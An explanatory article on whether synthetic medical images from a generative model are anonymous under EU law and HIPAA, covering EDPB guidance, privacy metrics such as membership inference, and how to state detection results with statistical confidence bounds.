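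The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), a case about an EU agency that had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed them to an outside firm under codes instead of names. The court held that such data are not always personal for the recipient. But the agency still had to tell the commenters about the recipient, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that identifiability depends on who has the data.

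A hospital that keeps its original scans could therefore recognise a near-copy that a distant research institute could not link to a patient. The institute cannot rely on its own inability to identify the patient if it might pass the images on. If a later recipient may have the means to do so, the EDPB considers the data personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the institute. A public release has to be safe even against another hospital that has scans of the same patients.

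A low average risk does not make a dataset anonymous, because the likelihood must be insignificant for every person in it. An attack that succeeds against one person can be enough to defeat the claim. However, the EDPB gives the example of an attacker who infers the salaries of all employees, gets one right and cannot tell which. That attack fails because the attacker has no confidence in any single result. The same reasoning supports a hospital's claim of anonymity if most of an attacker's matches are false, but not if the attacker can pick out a few reliable ones.

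The draft also offers three criteria. Data that meet all of them are anonymous, and data that fail one need a closer look:

- *No record isolation*: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- *No linkage*: nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person.
- *No inference*: nobody can derive something specific and meaningful about a person from the data.

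A near-copy would probably fail the linkage criterion. The EDPB suggests that records of a physiological state may pass if the state varies over time and many patients have similar values. The shape of a ribcage changes much less over time, which is why matching networks can link X-rays taken years apart. For the inference criterion, an auditor can compare what someone could infer from data produced with and without a person's record. Likelihood-ratio attacks make essentially this comparison, and differential privacy limits the difference.

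A hospital that shares its generator has to pass a similar test for the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) states that a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. A public model needs more testing than one that only employees can use. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. The EDPB also asks for records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the data protection authority cannot confirm from these records that the protection works, it may conclude that the hospital has breached its duty of accountability.

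In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule allows a hospital to share data as de-identified if a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis.

None of these texts sets an image-similarity threshold. They require the risk of identification to be "insignificant" or "very small", and both standards depend on the recipient. The European rules may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EDPB's July draft still uses the existing definition. The consultation on that draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

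### Why a similarity score cannot become a risk of 0.09

The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada apply a risk threshold of 0.09 to a related problem, the publication of clinical trial information by drug companies. The threshold is based on the number of people who share the same identifying details.

Suppose an attacker knows a trial participant's age, sex and country. These are *quasi-identifiers*, details that do not name anyone but may single out a person when combined. If k people share the same details, an attacker who picks one of their records at random is right with probability 1/k. A threshold of 0.09 therefore corresponds to groups of about 11 people, since 1/11 is about 0.091.

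The group used to calculate the risk of re-identification depends on what the attacker knows. If three women in a trial share the same details, and the attacker knows that the target took part, the risk is 1/3. If the attacker doesn't know this, and 300 women in the population share those details, the risk is 1/300. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) consider the population the more reliable default, because an attacker will rarely know who is in a sample.

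A cosine similarity does not measure how many people a synthetic image could match. Suppose two synthetic X-rays each have a similarity of 0.95 to their closest training image. If one is equally similar to the X-rays of 200 people, the probability of picking the right person is 0.005. If the other resembles only one patient, the probability is 1. Unlike a count of people, the similarity scale is also arbitrary. Squaring all the positive scores would turn 0.95 into 0.90 without changing which images are most alike.

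Even a perfectly calibrated sigmoid score must be corrected for how common true matches are before it can be read as the probability of a match. The corrected score is still not the chance that an attacker can identify the patient, because that also depends on what other information the attacker has.

An auditor could try to measure k directly by comparing a synthetic image with scans of many people and counting how many score at least as high as the training patient. If ten others do, the group has 11 members and the risk is about 0.09. But the group depends on the detector, and an attacker with a better one might rule out nine of the ten others, raising the risk to 0.5.

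### What the privacy experts agreed on

Pilgram and colleagues looked for a common standard for measuring privacy in synthetic tables, such as patient records with one row per person. They started from four literature reviews, ran simulations and wrote a critical report on the existing metrics. They then invited 20 experts, mainly from the editorial board of one data privacy journal and the committee of one conference, and 13 accepted. Experts from six privacy and health regulators commented on the report but did not vote.

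The panel rated statements anonymously on a five-point scale, seeing the group's previous ratings before each new round. This method, called a *Delphi process*, aims to stop dominant members from swaying the others. Voting ended after three rounds, when the ratings had stabilised, and all 13 experts took part in each round. The organisers defined consensus as the middle half of the ratings spanning no more than one point. The panel reached agreement on ten of the 11 statements and agreed that it was uncertain about the other.

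| Measure | The panel's position |
|---|---|
| Similarity score on its own | Do not use it to report privacy |
| ε from differential privacy | Not adequate unless close to zero; test the data as well |
| Membership inference | Use it, and compare the result with guessing |
| Inferring a sensitive attribute | Use it, and compare the result with that for people outside the training data |
| A limit of 0.2 on the membership score | Uncertain |

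The objection to similarity scores is that they measure *reconstruction*, which is reproducing a training record, rather than *identity disclosure*, which is assigning a record to the right person. If a table of 1,000 people records only their sex and whether they are privacy experts, and the four possible combinations are equally common, about 250 people share each one. Every synthetic record will exactly match many real ones, so a similarity score will indicate severe copying, but the chance of picking the right person is 1/250, or 0.004. If a generator copies a record that only two people share, the similarity is the same but the risk is 0.5. An auditor who treats similarity as risk without knowing the group size can greatly overstate the danger.

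Similarity scores can also understate the privacy risk. Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, in *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, cite attacks that succeed even though the synthetic data look unlike the originals. Publishing the scores can also help an attacker reconstruct records. The review covered 73 studies, none of them on images. Of the 67 that used synthetic data to protect privacy, only 31 evaluated privacy, mostly with similarity scores.

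For membership inference, the panel recommends a score that subtracts the success of guessing. If a share p of the candidates were in the training data, labelling everyone a member gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The relative score is

F_rel = (F1 − F1 from guessing) / (1 − F1 from guessing)

The winning entry in the 2023 ImageCLEF competition had an F1 of 0.802, while guessing gave 0.667. This corresponds to an F_rel of 0.41, about twice the proposed limit of 0.2. Some panel members considered any fixed limit inappropriate, and some thought there was too little evidence for a limit of 0.2.

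The candidates must also suit the attack being tested. In one simulation, Pilgram and colleagues trained a generator on 1,000 of 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. An attacker who tests only people from this group already knows their diagnosis and can learn only whether they were in the training data. To reveal an unknown diagnosis, the attacker would have to search among all 322,835 young people in the city, of whom 0.3% were in the training data, compared with 46% of those with HIV. Similarly, testing a generator trained on a tumour clinic's patients against held-out patients from the same clinic does not measure how well an outsider could discover who has a tumour.

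Two other recommendations also apply to images. One is to calculate the risk for all records, since guesses about which ones are vulnerable may be wrong. Testing rare prompts is useful but should not replace testing the rest. The other concerns which attributes attackers match on. In simulations on ten health datasets, matching on all 20 attributes gave a much lower membership score than matching on the best smaller combination, because each extra attribute gives the synthetic record another chance to differ. A score for a whole scan can likewise miss a copied lesion that an attacker would find by comparing only that region.

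The panel's agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, point out that the panel judged descriptions of metrics, although the report it received included simulations. The researchers deliberately leaked real records into synthetic tables and found that most metrics rose with the amount leaked. A metric can therefore help detect that a generator has started to copy, even if the metric's value is weak evidence of whether people can be identified.

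### When only one person fits

The objection to similarity scores assumes that many people share a record, but real chest and brain scans are distinctive enough for software to recognise patients. If an attacker has another scan of the patient, that patient may be the only person who matches. If the generator has also produced a near-copy of the patient's scan, the chance of picking the right person could approach 1, far above 0.09.

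Pilgram and colleagues accept that synthetic data are unsafe if a synthetic record closely resembles a training record that already has a high risk of identification. The disagreement about images is therefore mainly over the size of the group. The EDPB also notes that identification techniques tend to work better on detailed records with many attributes, and its definition of a record expressly includes images.

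Treating a near-copy as matching only one patient assumes both that the patient's body is unique and that the attacker knows something about the patients. Someone who knows nothing about them cannot trace the image to anyone. Another hospital can compare the whole ribcage with its own archive, but the evidence that bodies are unique comes from real scans in pools of hundreds or thousands of people, and a larger archive contains closer lookalikes.

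What the attacker would learn varies too. Someone who already has the exact training scan learns only that the generator was trained on it. Someone with an older scan might discover a disease that appeared later. But if the generator reproduced the patient's ribs and added a disease from the prompt, the diagnosis would be false, and it could still harm the patient if linked to them. Data protection law may still cover the image, because the EDPB warns that personal data extracted from a model can be inaccurate.

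In its draft, the EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody will want to re-identify patients, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but it does not count as a legal prohibition and cannot replace technical protection. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make it cheaper to gather the outside information an attacker needs.

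### Rewriting "no image exceeded the threshold"

Suppose a hospital has trained a generator on 50,000 chest X-rays and wants to share it. The hospital states in its release that "no image exceeded the threshold." This is true, but it would also be true if the hospital had tested only ten images, used a detector that never flags anything, or discarded every flagged image before counting.

With the number of images, a reader can at least calculate what the zero rules out. If the generator produces images that the detector would flag at a rate q, the chance that none of n independent images is flagged is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

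(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 10,000 images and no flags, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the detector would flag at most 0.03% of the generator's images.

Flagged images are not the same as leaks, because the detector misses some. If it finds a share s of the near-copies, the share of images flagged is at least s times the share that are near-copies. The upper bound on near-copies is therefore

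3 / (s × n)

False flags do not weaken this bound, since they can only make a count of zero less likely. But they make a zero implausible at a lenient threshold. LCMem's usual cut-off, for example, would produce about 500 false flags among 10,000 images, so a hospital that reported no flags should check for a bug. A credible zero requires a stricter threshold, and the hospital must measure the sensitivity again at that threshold.

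Suppose it finds a sensitivity of 40% for degraded near-copies and 10% for new images of the same patient. Both figures are invented for this example:

| Event | Sensitivity | Highest share of the generator's output | Highest number among the 10,000 checked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 40% | 0.075% | 5 |
| Same-patient match | 10% | 0.3% | 28 |

The last column applies if the hospital releases only the images it checked. If K of them are near-copies and the detector misses each with probability 0.6, it misses all K with probability 0.6^K, which falls below 5% at K = 6. Sharing the generator is riskier because recipients can keep producing images. At the upper bound, a million new images would include about 750 near-copies and 3,000 same-patient matches.

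A more informative statement would be:

> We generated 10,000 chest X-rays with independent random seeds, using prompts drawn at random from those we expect recipients to use, and discarded none. We compared each with all 50,000 training X-rays, using version 2 of our matching network and a threshold that none of 5,000 held-out X-rays reached. No synthetic image reached that threshold. In tests on real X-rays, the network found 40% of degraded copies and 10% of new images of the same patient at this threshold. If it detects leaks from the generator equally well, then with 95% confidence at most 0.075% of the generator's images are near-copies and at most 0.3% are same-patient matches. These limits apply to recipients who use ordinary prompts. We have not tested rare prompts chosen to extract a particular patient's X-ray, or membership inference using the generator itself.

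The most doubtful assumption is that real leaks are as easy to detect as the test images. If the network fails to recognise one patient because the generator always redraws the same rib, it may miss every copy of that patient, however many images the hospital checks. The sensitivity is also an estimate, so a cautious hospital would calculate the bound from the lower end of its confidence interval. Independent seeds are not enough if the prompts differ from those recipients will use. Replacing flagged images until 10,000 have passed would make a count of zero flagged images meaningless, so the hospital must report how many it discarded.

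Even the longer statement doesn't establish anonymity under EU law. A generator at the upper bound could be copying a single patient about once in every 1,300 images, and the legal test applies to that patient as much as to the others. The hospital would still have to explain who could obtain the generator, what other scans they might have, and why the likelihood of identification is insignificant for each training patient. The statement should also be dated. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically because identification techniques improve and more outside information becomes available.
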